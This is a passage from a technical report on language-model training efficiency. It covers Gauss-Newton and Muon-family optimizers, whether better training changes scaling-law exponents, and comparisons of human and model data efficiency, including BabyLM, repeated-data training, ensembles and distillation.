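Abreu and colleagues avoided storing or inverting the Gauss-Newton matrix by building the bowl that it describes and training on that bowl. Each step had four stages:

1. They linearized the model, replacing each score with a straight-line function of the parameters that has the right value and slopes at the current point.
2. They replaced the loss with a quadratic function of those linearized scores. Together, these replacements give a bowl whose curvature is the Gauss-Newton matrix and whose minimum is the Gauss-Newton step.
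3. They ran Muon on the bowl for many small batches to get close to its minimum. For the 150-million-parameter model, each batch had 128 passages of 1,024 tokens.
4. They tried 100%, 71%, 50%, 35% and 25% of the resulting move and kept whichever gave the lowest real loss.

The batch size of such a step is the total amount of text used in the third stage. The line search was essential for stable training. Starting the next step's search from the point Muon had reached before the line search shortened the move also helped. This suggests that Muon had not fully minimized the bowl, which Abreu and colleagues acknowledge. Minimizing it more fully might reduce the number of steps further.

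They also tested a layerwise version, which builds a separate quadratic approximation for each layer while holding the other layers fixed. It computes each layer's move independently, combines the moves, and then runs a line search that can shrink the combined move to as little as 4% of its full size. A third version kept the linearized model but used the exact loss instead of its quadratic approximation.

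The models had 45 million and 150 million parameters. Every run started from a model trained with AdamW on 5% of the compute-optimal amount of text.

### Few steps at very large batches

For the main comparison, Abreu and colleagues trained the larger model to a loss of 3.25, using batches so large that even larger ones would not reduce the number of steps much. The token totals below are the number of steps multiplied by the batch size. The Muon row relies on their statement that Muon needed 16 times as many steps as full Gauss-Newton.

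| Method | Steps | Tokens per step | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Gauss-Newton | 54 | 240 million | 13 billion |
| Layerwise Gauss-Newton | 78 | 120 million | 9.4 billion |
| SOAP | 292 | 240 million | 70 billion |
| Muon | about 860 | 40 million | about 35 billion |

Full Gauss-Newton needed 5.4 times fewer steps than SOAP. Abreu and colleagues report a 3.4-fold gain over SOAP for the layerwise version, but their step counts, 292 for SOAP and 78 for layerwise, give a 3.7-fold gain. The layerwise run used half the batch size, so the comparison may slightly understate the gain it can achieve.

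The gains appeared only at large batches. With about 3 billion training tokens each, Gauss-Newton and SOAP reached similar losses at batch sizes up to 4 million tokens, and Gauss-Newton reached lower losses at larger ones. With 120 million tokens per batch, Gauss-Newton reached a loss of 3.45 in about 20 steps, while AdamW's loss was still above 4.4. AdamW reached 3.4 on the same amount of text with batches of 1.2 million tokens, but that takes roughly 2,400 steps.

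In a separate test with a target loss of 3.4, the number of steps AdamW needed leveled off at batches of about 4 million tokens. Muon and SOAP kept improving up to about 12 million, with little further gain by 40 million. Gauss-Newton was still improving at 40 million. The noisy quadratic model predicts this pattern.

The layerwise result is the most useful one for designing optimizers. The layerwise method, which ignores coupling between layers, needed only 1.4 times as many steps as the full method, even though Granziol and Juarev found strong coupling between the layers of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo also treat each layer's matrix separately, so most of their shortfall at large batches probably comes from their rough estimates of curvature within each layer.

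Using the exact loss on the linearized model made little difference to the optimizer's performance in these tests, although Meterez and colleagues found that this version predicts ordinary training better than the fully quadratic one, especially early on. The more important error seems to be treating the network as linear.

The exact ratios are less certain than the overall pattern. Abreu and colleagues reused AdamW and Muon settings they had tuned for runs of a fixed length, and searched a limited range of learning rates for SOAP. They adjusted the Gauss-Newton settings by hand because each run took so much computation. Better tuning could change the 5.4-fold figure in either direction, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between 3.45 and 4.4.

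### The text, arithmetic and time behind 54 steps

The 5.4-fold reduction in steps does not mean that training needs 5.4 times less text. SOAP used 70 billion tokens only because the experiment ran it with batches far larger than its critical batch size. A developer who wanted to use less text would choose much smaller batches.

Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, lowering the loss from 3.40 to 3.25 takes roughly 1.9 times as many tokens. AdamW with batches of 1.2 million tokens reached 3.40 on 3 billion tokens, so it would need about 5.7 billion to reach 3.25. The 54-step run used 13 billion, more than twice as many. The formula was fitted to other models and other text, but only a large error would change the conclusion.

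The experiment also could not have found a saving in training text, because its inner Muon steps train on an approximation of the loss. Running Muon on the real loss with the same small batches should work at least as well, and Abreu and colleagues treat that run as the upper bound for their method. For the same reason, the similar results for SOAP and Gauss-Newton below 4 million tokens are only weak evidence that exact curvature is useless there. A different way of solving for the step might do better, although the noisy quadratic model suggests the gains would be modest.

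The experiment did not reduce the number of sequential updates either. Each inner batch had 131,072 tokens, so a 240-million-token step contained about 1,800 Muon updates, each starting from the result of the last, and the 54 steps contained almost 100,000. Ordinary Muon with the same small batches would need about 44,000 updates to process 5.7 billion tokens. The result shows that 54 steps on the real loss surface can be enough, but each step would have to be computed quickly and in parallel before the method could shorten a training run.

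The most efficient version of the code adds one forward pass to each inner update, which is a third more arithmetic by the usual count of six operations per parameter per token. Abreu and colleagues say that their implementation runs about 1.5 times slower than standard training, but the run times they list suggest a larger gap. For a fixed amount of text, ordinary runs took 6 to 20 hours on one chip, while Gauss-Newton runs took one to three days on four chips, or at least about five times the chip time. Some of the Gauss-Newton runs may have used slower code.

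Developers who have many chips and want to finish training sooner could therefore benefit most. NVIDIA's 30-billion-parameter Muon run already used batches of 25 million tokens, which is in the range where Gauss-Newton clearly beat SOAP on the 150-million-parameter model. But the noise scale rises as the loss falls, and the larger model reaches a much lower loss. A batch of 25 million tokens may therefore be ordinary for a model of that size, and exact curvature might have an advantage only at even larger batches.

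### Cheaper approximations

Several optimizers from 2026 are designed to improve on Muon's approximation of each layer's curvature, using a small fraction of the computation that a near-exact curvature step needs. *Mousse* (2026) rescales the gradient with Shampoo's two tables before applying Muon's orthogonalization. In tests that varied the peak learning rate, it reached a lower final loss than AdamW, Muon and SOAP in models with 160 million to 800 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens.

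*The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (2026) derives a related correction from a simplified quadratic model of the loss. The optimizer divides the gradient by a matrix of how strongly the layer's inputs vary together, then orthogonalizes the result. On older versions of the modded-nanogpt benchmark, it reached the target loss in 6% fewer steps and over 4% less time than Muon. The method assumes that the loss's curvature with respect to a layer's outputs is the same for every token, and the tests used only one chip.

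*Second-Order Muon Done Right* (Che, 2026) cites the layerwise Gauss-Newton result as evidence that accurate curvature is valuable. Che's optimizer, Go-Muon, builds one table from a layer's inputs and another from the slopes at its outputs, as K-FAC does. It raises both tables to the power −1/4 and applies them before and after the orthogonalization. Applying them only before can produce an update that points uphill, as Che shows with a 2 × 2 example.

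Go-Muon recomputes its tables every fourth step, which shortened the average step by about 20%. Its training loss, averaged over parts of the run, was 0.38% lower than Muon's on Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, and 3.71% lower on a small file of Shakespeare. On an arithmetic task with remainders, it reached lasting 99% accuracy on unseen problems after 290 updates, one-eighth of the 2,320 Muon needed. However, the test used only one random start for each version of the task, and success on such tasks often comes suddenly after a long delay that may have little to do with how fast a language model learns.

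The 6% saving and the 11-fold gap in steps between Muon and layerwise Gauss-Newton were measured at very different batch sizes. The modded-nanogpt optimizer track uses roughly half a million tokens per step (about 3,300 steps for 1.7 billion tokens), while the layerwise run used 120 million. The noisy quadratic model predicts small gains at the smaller batch size and large gains at the larger one. Training with Mousse, Newton-Muon or Go-Muon on batches of tens of millions of tokens, with SOAP retuned for the same batches, would show how much of the layerwise gain a less compute-intensive approximation can recover.

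## Why loss falls as a power of compute, and whether better training changes the power

Loss falls roughly as a power of training compute. An optimizer that reduces the compute needed to train a small model by a factor of 1.4 may give the same reduction for a model a thousand times larger, a greater one, or none. If the optimizer is equivalent to multiplying compute by a constant, it shifts the loss curve without changing the exponent, and the reduction factor is the same at every scale. A larger exponent makes loss fall faster as compute increases, so the reduction factor grows with scale.

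### A shifted curve and a steeper one

Suppose that the reducible loss, the part above the loss of a perfect predictor, is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is training compute. Halving the reducible loss then takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. An algorithm that makes training twice as compute-efficient has the same effect as doubling C, which lowers the reducible loss by 3.4%. If a better algorithm instead changed the exponent to −0.06, halving the reducible loss would take about 100,000 times as much compute.

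The table compares these cases, starting from a reducible loss of 1. Its last column gives the constant multiplier that would match the steeper curve at each scale.

| Growth in compute | Exponent 0.05 | With a twofold multiplier | Exponent 0.06 | Equivalent multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 100-fold | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 2.5 |
| 10,000-fold | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 6.3 |
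| Million-fold | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 15.8 |

The exponent of 0.05 is only an illustration. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) surveyed published fits in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* and found exponents near 0.05 in nearly all of those that describe the total loss, with no separate term for the irreducible part. For the reducible part alone, they calculate an exponent of about 0.154 from the original Chinchilla fit, and the corrected constants give 0.178. Halving the reducible loss would then take about 90 or 50 times the compute, respectively, rather than the million times implied by 0.05. But this would lower Chinchilla's total loss by only 4%, because the reducible part is 8% of the total.

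### How uneven curvature produces a power law

On a bowl with a finite condition number, gradient descent eventually removes a fixed fraction of the remaining loss at every step, so the loss falls much faster than a power law. A power law appears when there is always a flatter direction left to learn.

Let the i-th steepest direction of a bowl have curvature i^−p and contribute i^−q to the starting loss, with q above 1 so the total is finite. With a learning rate of 1, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error along that direction by 1 − i^−p.

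1. After t steps, most of the error has gone from directions with curvature above about 1/t and most of it remains in the others.
2. The curvature i^−p equals 1/t when i = t^(1/p), so training has learned about t^(1/p) directions.
3. The contributions of all directions beyond the n-th add up to roughly n^−(q−1), times a constant.
4. Putting n = t^(1/p) into that sum gives a remaining loss proportional to t^−((q−1)/p).

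With p = 2 and q = 2, the loss starts at 1.64. After 100 steps, training has learned about 10 directions and the loss is 0.063. After 10,000 steps, it has learned about 100 directions and the loss is 0.0063. Taking 100 times as many steps cuts the loss by a factor of 10, so the exponent is one half.

With the right tuning and no noise, momentum can double this exponent. It needs only about √κ steps where gradient descent needs κ, so t steps are enough to learn directions with curvature as low as 1/t². Training then learns about t^(2/p) directions, and the exponent becomes 2(q−1)/p. In the example, 100 steps would do roughly what 10,000 did before. The gain can be smaller in practice. For Nesterov's standard method, *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* gives an exponent 1 higher than gradient descent's, which is less than double if gradient descent's exponent is above 1.

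The same paper represents a model of finite size by letting it use only the first d directions. The directions it can't use contribute a loss of about d^−(q−1), however long training lasts. The total loss is the sum of this term, the loss from unfinished training and the irreducible loss, the same three parts as in Chinchilla's formula. Once the model has learned the flattest of the d directions, the power law ends and the remaining training error falls exponentially.

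Because a developer needs compute for model size as well as data, raising the data exponent raises the compute exponent by a smaller proportion. If an optimizer doubled the data exponent in the corrected Chinchilla formula from 0.366 to 0.732, the compute exponent would rise only from 0.178 to 0.236, and halving the reducible loss would take about 19 times the compute instead of 49.

Besides uneven curvature, the power law could come from the way networks turn scores into probabilities, which makes near-certain predictions slow to learn. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) derives a power law from this effect without assuming one in the data. It reports that different optimizers reach the same data exponent of one third when their settings are optimal. If this theory is right, changing the optimizer can shift the loss curve but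 not change its exponent. Published Chinchilla fits are compatible with it, but their data exponents range from 0.28 to 0.37, which is wide enough to fit many others.

### Gradient noise and a finite model

A fuller toy model, called power-law random features, includes both noise and limited size. The data have a power-law spectrum, and the learner sees them only through d random mixtures of the underlying variables. Ferbach, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD*, split its loss under SGD with small batches into four terms. For p above 1, these are:

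- the loss in directions that training has not yet learned, which falls as t^−((q−1)/p), as before;
- the loss that comes from the model's finite size, which training cannot reduce;
- an error from the random mixing, which is proportional to t^−(1−1/p) / d;
- the loss from gradient noise, which falls as t^−(2−1/p).

The largest term sets the slope of the loss curve. With p = 2, the noise term has an exponent of 1.5. If q is 2, the unlearned directions have an exponent of 0.5, so their loss shrinks more slowly and noise doesn't affect the slope. *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) identifies a region of such cases, where SGD has the same loss curve as gradient descent without noise. If q is 5, noise-free training would have an exponent of 2, but noise limits it to 1.5. The mixing error falls even more slowly, so it can become the largest term late in a run and flatten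 the curve until the loss reaches the limit set by model size.

In this model, the correct output follows exactly from the data, so gradient noise fades as the loss falls. Text is never fully predictable, so the noise persists in language model training, which is a reason to be cautious about applying these exponents there.

### Momentum with a growing memory

Ordinary momentum averages gradients over a fixed number of recent steps. In the random-features model, it has the same effect as a larger learning rate and leaves the exponents unchanged. Nesterov's method averages over a period that gets longer as training continues, but when the gradients are noisy, the noise accumulates and training diverges.

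Ferbach and colleagues propose a compromise, dimension-adapted Nesterov acceleration (DANA). Its memory of past gradients grows as in Nesterov's method, but the weight on the averaged gradient grows more slowly, which stops the noise from building up. They prove that the best version has larger exponents than SGD when p is above 1. This version multiplies the exponent for unlearned directions by 2 − 1/p, so with p = 2 and q = 2 the exponent rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Ideal acceleration without noise would raise it to 1.

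A difference in exponents can greatly reduce the number of training steps. With p = 2.2, SGD needs about d^2.2 steps to reach the limit set by model size, and DANA needs about d^1.42. For d = 1,000, ignoring constant factors, SGD needs about 4 million steps and DANA about 19,000.

The 2025 experiments on real text used two-layer LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network. DANA's exponent was larger than SGD's over a range of settings. Training diverged with too little damping, and DANA did no better than SGD with too much. But SGD is a weak baseline for language, and Adam appeared to have the same exponents as SGD in the random-features model.

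The 2026 study by Ferbach and colleagues is a stronger test. They combined DANA with Adam's rescaling to make ADANA and trained transformers with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. ADANA's compute multiplier over a tuned AdamW reached 1.4, and the advantage held or grew as models got larger. Some of the advantage came from letting weight decay shrink during the run, a simpler change that alone gave AdamW a multiplier of about 1.1.

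To look for a change in exponent, they fitted this formula to each optimizer's losses:

L = a + b × C^−c + e × C^−f

The b term describes the steep early part of the curve, and the e term describes the slower decline at large scale. Across AdamW, Muon, AdEMAMix and ADANA, the early exponent c stayed between 0.211 and 0.218, and the large-scale exponent f was 0.029 or 0.030. The researchers therefore describe the gain as a shift in the curve, but they want larger experiments to confirm it.

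A multiplier can grow even if the optimizers' exponents look identical. An exponent only 1.7% larger for the new optimizer would raise the multiplier from 1.2 to 1.4 over a 10,000-fold range of compute, and these fits could not detect a difference that small. In a single power law fitted to the AdamW runs, changing the limit placed on the irreducible loss moved the exponent from 0.048 to 0.074.

### Do Muon and SOAP steepen the curve?

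Better preconditioners raise the exponent in some simple settings. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) measured how loss falls with model size in random-feature regression. With a spectrum resembling that of language, the exponent was about 0.12 for gradient descent and 0.31 for the natural gradient, which rescales the gradient with the full Fisher matrix. At these exponents, halving the loss would take a model about 320 times larger with gradient descent and 9 times larger with the natural gradient. Ramani and Jain leave open whether this result applies to large language models, where some evidence suggests that the advantage shrinks with scale.

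*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) reports a steeper curve for Muon than for SGD in a real language model of about 100 million parameters, trained on up to 10 billion tokens. But a comparison with SGD at a constant learning rate doesn't show that Muon has a better exponent than AdamW.

Comparisons with AdamW show no consistent improvement in the exponent. The 2026 survey by Ferbach and colleagues extracts exponents of 0.049 to 0.051 from the results of Qiu and colleagues for all the optimizers tested. The survey also includes a gain from changing how the network is set up. Nolan Dey and colleagues got 0.056 instead of 0.051 with a scheme called CompleteP. If the difference is real and the trend continues that far, halving the total loss would take about 240,000 times as much compute instead of 800,000 times. But fitting choices alone can change an exponent by well over 10%, which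 is about the size of this difference.

Wen and colleagues fitted separate Chinchilla-style formulas for AdamW and Muon, and found a smaller, and therefore worse, data exponent for Muon (0.207, against 0.280 for AdamW). They used these fits to predict that Muon falls behind at 7 billion parameters. But at that size, with 20 tokens per parameter, the predicted losses differ by only 0.002 nats, less than the typical error of either fit (0.003 and 0.005). The fits also have different irreducible losses, 1.73 for AdamW and 1.81 for Muon. These should be equal, because both optimizers trained on the same text and the loss of a perfect predictor doesn't depend on the training method. The prediction and the difference in exponents are therefore both weak evidence that Muon scales worse than AdamW.

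*Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* shows how unreliable such separate fits are. Volkova, Safaryan and two co-authors trained models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters on 30 to 200 tokens per parameter, using five optimizers. They refitted the formula repeatedly, leaving out one run each time. For AdamW, the constant A in the model-size penalty averaged 4,966 across these refits, with a standard deviation of 4,612. Over a narrow range of model sizes, a larger exponent nearly offsets a larger constant, so very different formulas fit the same runs about equally well.

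Volkova and colleagues therefore gave every optimizer AdamW's exponents and fitted only two multipliers for each, one on the amount of data and one on the number of parameters. These restricted formulas fit the existing runs less closely than formulas fitted separately to each optimizer. But when fitted only to models below 1 billion parameters, they predicted the losses of the 1.5-billion-parameter model with less than half the error of the separate fits.

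| Optimizer | Data multiplier, Llama-style models | Data multiplier, OLMo-style models |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Muon | 1.41 | 2.08 |
| SOAP | 1.75 | 2.57 |

The parameter multipliers stayed close to 1. Within this range, a better optimizer has much the same effect as multiplying the amount of training text by a constant, and it does little to reduce the extra loss from using a small model. The size of the multiplier depends heavily on the architecture and data. It also depends on which resource is measured. SOAP's multiplier fell from 2.57 to 1.44 when the researchers fitted running time instead of tokens.

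A better loss curve may not lead to a better finished model. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compared models after further training on new tasks. Beyond a certain amount of pre-training text, the AdamW models did better than the Muon models. Larger models reached this point with fewer tokens per parameter.

### Learned features and selected data

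Letting a network learn its own features can also change the exponent. In 2024, Blake Bordelon and colleagues analyzed a toy network that adapts its internal features during training and compared it with one whose features stay fixed. On hard problems, where the fixed network's loss falls with training time t as t^−s with s below 1, learning features raises the exponent to 2s/(1 + s), so an exponent of 0.2 becomes 0.33. On easier problems, it doesn't change the exponent. Image classifiers and small networks fitted to artificial curves behaved similarly. Language models already learn their own features, so current training probably achieves much of this gain.

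Data pruning, training on a chosen part of the available data, could in principle do better than any power law. Suppose a learner has to find a threshold between 0 and 1 from examples labeled "above" or "below". A million random examples locate it to within about a millionth. If each example is instead chosen from the middle of the range where the threshold could still lie, 20 are enough, because each one halves that range. The developer still needs a pool of about a million examples to find those 20, so pruning reduces training compute but not data collection.

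Ben Sorscher and colleagues proved a result of this sort in 2022 for a simple linear classifier, assuming an ideal way to rank the examples. They also saw error fall faster than a power law in some tests on image classifiers, but most of the existing ranking methods worked poorly on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For language models, the evidence suggests a constant gain. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called D4, which uses a trained model's internal representations to select varied documents and drop near-duplicates. Its developers reported savings of about 20% in training a model with 6.7 billion parameters.

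### Limits that no optimizer removes

Loss cannot fall below a floor called the irreducible loss. About 8% of Chinchilla's loss lies above this floor. Roughly half of that 8% is due to the model's finite size, and better optimizers barely changed this part in tests by Volkova and colleagues. That leaves about 4% of the total loss for better training to remove, though small changes in loss can greatly affect what a model can do. Nobody can measure the floor directly, and estimates depend on both the text and the fitted formula. For their own data, Ferbach and colleagues (2026) estimated it at about 1.04 nats with a single power law and 0.11 nats with the two-term formula.

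Rare facts also limit how fast loss can fall. Unless a learner can infer a fact from other facts, it has to see the fact at least once. Suppose the i-th most common fact appears with a frequency proportional to i^−1.5. After D tokens, even a learner that remembers everything at first sight will not know facts rarer than about one in D. Those facts make up a share of the text proportional to D^−1/3, so halving the share takes eight times as much text. A learner that needs to see each fact 100 times has the same exponent but needs 100 times the text. Better memory could therefore greatly reduce the text needed without making the loss curve steeper.

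Gan and colleagues summarize a 2024 study which found that the number of facts a model could memorize grew linearly with its size. The number also grew with more passes through the data, but followed a negative exponential, so each extra pass added less.

Some problems take a lot of computation to solve even when a small amount of data is enough to determine the answer. In sparse parity, each example is a string of bits, and the label says whether the number of ones among a few hidden positions is odd or even. With 100 bits and 4 hidden positions, there are about 3.9 million sets of positions to consider. Each example rules out about half of the wrong sets, so a few dozen examples would identify the right one. But the gradient is almost no help in finding it, because a model that uses only three of the four correct positions does no better than chance.

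In 2022, Boaz Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of networks on this problem with SGD. The number of steps needed grew as the number of bits raised to a power proportional to the number of hidden positions. That is close to a proven limit for methods that learn only from noisy averages over the data, as gradient methods do. The loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly, but the researchers detected steady progress in the weights before then. So a long plateau doesn't always mean that training has stalled or that another optimizer would finish much sooner.

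An algorithm that does not use gradients can sometimes avoid this limit. If every label is correct, ordinary algebra finds the hidden positions from roughly as many examples as there are bits. That method fails when some labels are wrong, and nobody knows a fast alternative. It is also unclear how much of language models' remaining loss comes from problems like this one.

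## How much is learned from each token of text

A better optimizer lowers the loss on the training text in fewer steps, but the network doesn't necessarily learn more from that text, because many different networks can fit one sample of text equally well and still make different predictions about another sample.

Suppose a learner sees the numbers 2, 4 and 8 and has to predict the fourth. Doubling the last number gives 16. The rule n² − n + 2, where n is the position in the list, also fits all three numbers but gives 14. Both rules have zero training error, so an optimizer that reaches zero error instantly doesn't help the learner choose between them. The choice depends on the learner's inductive bias, its built-in preference for some rules over others.

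When a model trains on each piece of text only once, the training loss stays close to the loss on new text, so Muon and SOAP can save tokens as well as steps. The two losses separate when a developer runs out of text and repeats it. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. The loss on held-out text fell at first and then rose, because the model had begun to overfit, or learn chance patterns in the sample. After that point, even a perfect optimizer for the training loss would only make the model worse on new text sooner.

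### A child's words and a model's tokens

The main reason to expect large gains in data efficiency is the comparison with people. *Headroom for AI development* starts from a reading speed of 300 words per second. It must mean per minute, because it converts this to 6.5 tokens per second at 1.3 tokens per word. Speech is about half as fast, and children spend much of the day asleep or hearing nothing, so the essay settles on an overall average of one token per second. At that rate, a billion tokens take about 31 years.

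In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood, assuming 2,000 words an hour. A rate of one token per second would give about 570 million by age 18. The difference is small compared with the tens or hundreds of trillions of tokens that Patel estimates for frontier models. Ten trillion tokens are 50,000 times his figure for an adult, and 100 trillion are 500,000 times. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) give a smaller gap of three or four orders of magnitude. They count only the words a child needs to acquire language, which they put below 100 million.

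### Evolution as pre-training

People don't start from random weights. Perhaps evolution did most of the training, and learning in childhood only adjusts the result. Prior knowledge clearly speeds up learning, whether it comes from evolution or experience. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues altered a simple video game so that players could no longer recognize its objects by sight. People then took over 20 minutes to finish it, up from under two.

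The genome, however, is too small to hold anything like a model's weights. *Headroom for AI development* notes that humans and chimpanzees differ by about 35 million base pairs after about 10 million years of separate evolution. If language emerged within the last million years, and half the changes occurred in the human lineage, only about 1.75 million base pairs, or 3.5 million bits, could account for it. All the DNA that the essay counts as brain-related holds only about 2 billion bits, while Patel puts the size of frontier models at terabytes.

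A few million bits could still specify a learning rule, a wiring plan or a set of rewards. Patel thinks evolution found something like this, closer to good settings and loss functions than to finished weights. If he is right, evolution explains the gap, but the comparison is still fair. A compact design that greatly speeds up learning is what people mean by a better algorithm, though such a design may be very hard to find.

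Trained language models can also learn quickly, often picking up an unfamiliar notation from one example in a prompt. But they need a lot of training text to acquire this ability. The organizers of BabyLM, a yearly contest in training models on child-sized amounts of text, wanted to test entries by prompting but found that the models had too little data to learn reliably that way. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a mechanism needed for this ability appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which would take 80 to 160 years to read at one token per second.

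Driving is a harder case to judge. Patel contrasts a teenager's 20 hours of practice with the far larger amount of data used to train self-driving cars. But the teenager has also spent 16 years moving around in the world, and the car's network must fit on a small onboard computer. Still, nobody has shown that a general learning algorithm could take in 16 years of varied experience and then learn to drive in 20 hours.

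### Sensory data

Words are a small part of what a child takes in, and nobody knows how many tokens the rest is worth. Patel guesses tens to hundreds of billions by adulthood. *Headroom for AI development* takes the saying that a picture is worth a thousand words literally and gets a trillion tokens by age 31. That is about a tenth of the training tokens it assumes for GPT-4.

Counting in bits reverses the comparison. In 2006, Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. At that rate, a 12-year-old who has been awake for about 200 million seconds has received about 2 × 10¹⁵ bits from one eye. At Chinchilla's loss of about 2.8 bits per token, a training set of 40 trillion tokens holds about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bits, so the eye has delivered almost 20 times as much. Much of that signal is repetitive, though, and it is unclear how much helps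 with learning language.

Blind and deaf people offer better evidence than either count. Patel points out that they are as generally intelligent as everyone else, and argues that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million language tokens. So no single sense can explain the gap. This is weaker evidence that the senses together can't explain it, because a blind child still hears, touches and moves, and a deaf child watches people sign.

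Adding pictures has not helped small language models so far. The BabyLM contest let entrants train on captioned images, and *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that none of these entries beat the organizers' baselines. Captioned photographs capture little of what a child experiences, and Charpentier and colleagues suggest that the design of this part of the contest may explain the poor results.

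### Larger brains

Larger models need less text to reach the same loss, and the brain is very large. Patel compares its about 100 trillion synapses with the roughly 5 trillion parameters in a frontier model, although a synapse may be equivalent to more or less than one parameter.

The Chinchilla formula limits what size can do, because it simply adds the penalties for a finite model and for finite training. With the corrected constants, these are 0.081 and 0.075 nats for Chinchilla. An infinitely large model would have no size penalty, so the training penalty could rise to 0.156 nats without raising the loss. The text needed would fall by a factor of

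(0.156 / 0.075)^(1/0.3658) ≈ 7.4

That is 190 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. Patel uses the original constants, calculates a reduction of about tenfold, and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

This calculation stretches the formula far beyond the runs behind it, but Kim and colleagues found something similar with real models that were very large for their text. On 200 million tokens, their best single models followed

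loss = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. At 1.4 billion parameters, the second term is already down to about 0.035 nats, so even infinite size would add little. Neither result rules out that a larger network with a different learning rule could do much better.

### Choosing what to learn

Children look at what interests them, ask questions and are corrected when they make mistakes. In principle, choosing examples well can greatly reduce the number a learner needs, as in the earlier problem of finding a threshold.

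BabyLM tried a version of this in 2025. In the organizers' baseline, a small model completed passages from the training text and a larger one, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrote the completions. The small model then trained on the rewritten completions and learned to prefer them to its own. Some entrants improved on this baseline, but none outperformed the models that other teams had trained on text alone. This was a first attempt with an artificial teacher, so it is weak evidence about what better interaction could achieve. For three years, many entrants have also tried the simpler idea of presenting the text in a planned order, such as easy to hard, but the most effective entries have relied on other changes.

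### Knowledge that no person has

A frontier model learns something about medicine, tax law and thousands of software libraries, in dozens of languages, which no person does. Learning that much more requires more text under any algorithm, because a learner has to see most rare facts at least once. Comparing the total tokens that models and people learn from therefore exaggerates the gap in their efficiency.

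Breadth is unlikely to explain all of the difference. Patel estimates that ten trillion tokens is as much as 50,000 adults have been exposed to in total, so the model would need to know as much as 50,000 people with no knowledge in common for breadth to account for the difference. Patel also notes that pre-trained models still need examples from hundreds of human experts for each professional skill, whereas an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a programming language. He thinks AI companies can afford this inefficiency because they can spread the cost of teaching a skill once over billions of uses.

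### Training on a child's supply of words

BabyLM removes most of the difference in breadth by limiting entrants to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division. In 2024, entrants did better by repeating the text many times. Since 2025, the organizers have limited training to about ten passes over the text, partly because no child hears the same sentence hundreds of times and partly to help teams with few chips. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the rules still don't limit the number of operations.

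The winners have mostly changed the architecture or the training task. In 2025, they included a mixture-of-experts model and a diffusion model, which learns to restore corrupted text. The best system on language tasks in the 10-million-word division was a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words using the words on both sides. The choice of hidden words changed during training.

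In *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), encoder-only models, which usually train by filling in hidden words, won all three tracks. This may be because hiding different words on each pass turns one sentence into many exercises. But 13 of the 18 teams entered encoder-only models, and a GPT-style model came third overall, so the result is only mild evidence for this training method. Encoder-only models are also poorly suited to writing text.

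Charpentier and colleagues found no consistent link between training compute and score, which suggests that a better objective or architecture can sometimes get more from the same text without more compute. But the contest ranks models by test scores, so its results don't directly show how much text a method saves.

### Repetition, regularization and ensembles

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go if text were scarce and compute unlimited. In most experiments, they trained on only 200 million tokens of web text and measured the loss on held-out text from the same source.

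The standard recipe repeated the text and used larger models, with the number of passes tuned for each size. This soon stopped working, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss was about 3.75. Much stronger weight decay fixed this. The largest models did best with a weight decay of 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1, and the loss then fell steadily as models grew.

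Kim and colleagues did better still by training identical networks from different random starts and averaging their scores for each possible next token. Averaging probabilities instead is simpler and shows why this helps. If one model gives the actual next token a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.02, their surprises are 0.69 and 3.91 nats, or 2.30 on average. The averaged probability is 0.26, which has a surprise of 1.35. Averaging helps only when the models disagree, so they must have learned different things from the same text. Together, three 300-million-parameter models got below the 3.43 that the formula predicts for a single infinitely large one.

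The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, reduced the text needed 3.75-fold compared with the standard recipe. One such model alone reduced it 2.09-fold. Their headline figure of 5.17-fold is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models. Savings were similar with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the fitted data exponents for all the recipes were between 0.23 and 0.24. As with better optimizers, the methods seem to shift the loss curve without making it steeper.

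Distillation, in which a new "student" model learns from the output of a trained "teacher", can spare a developer from running the whole ensemble. Kim and colleagues had eight 300-million-parameter models write new text, then trained one model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model trained in the ordinary way. Even a student with only one teacher did better than that teacher. This is strong evidence that ordinary training misses usable information in the original text, because the teachers learned only from that text.

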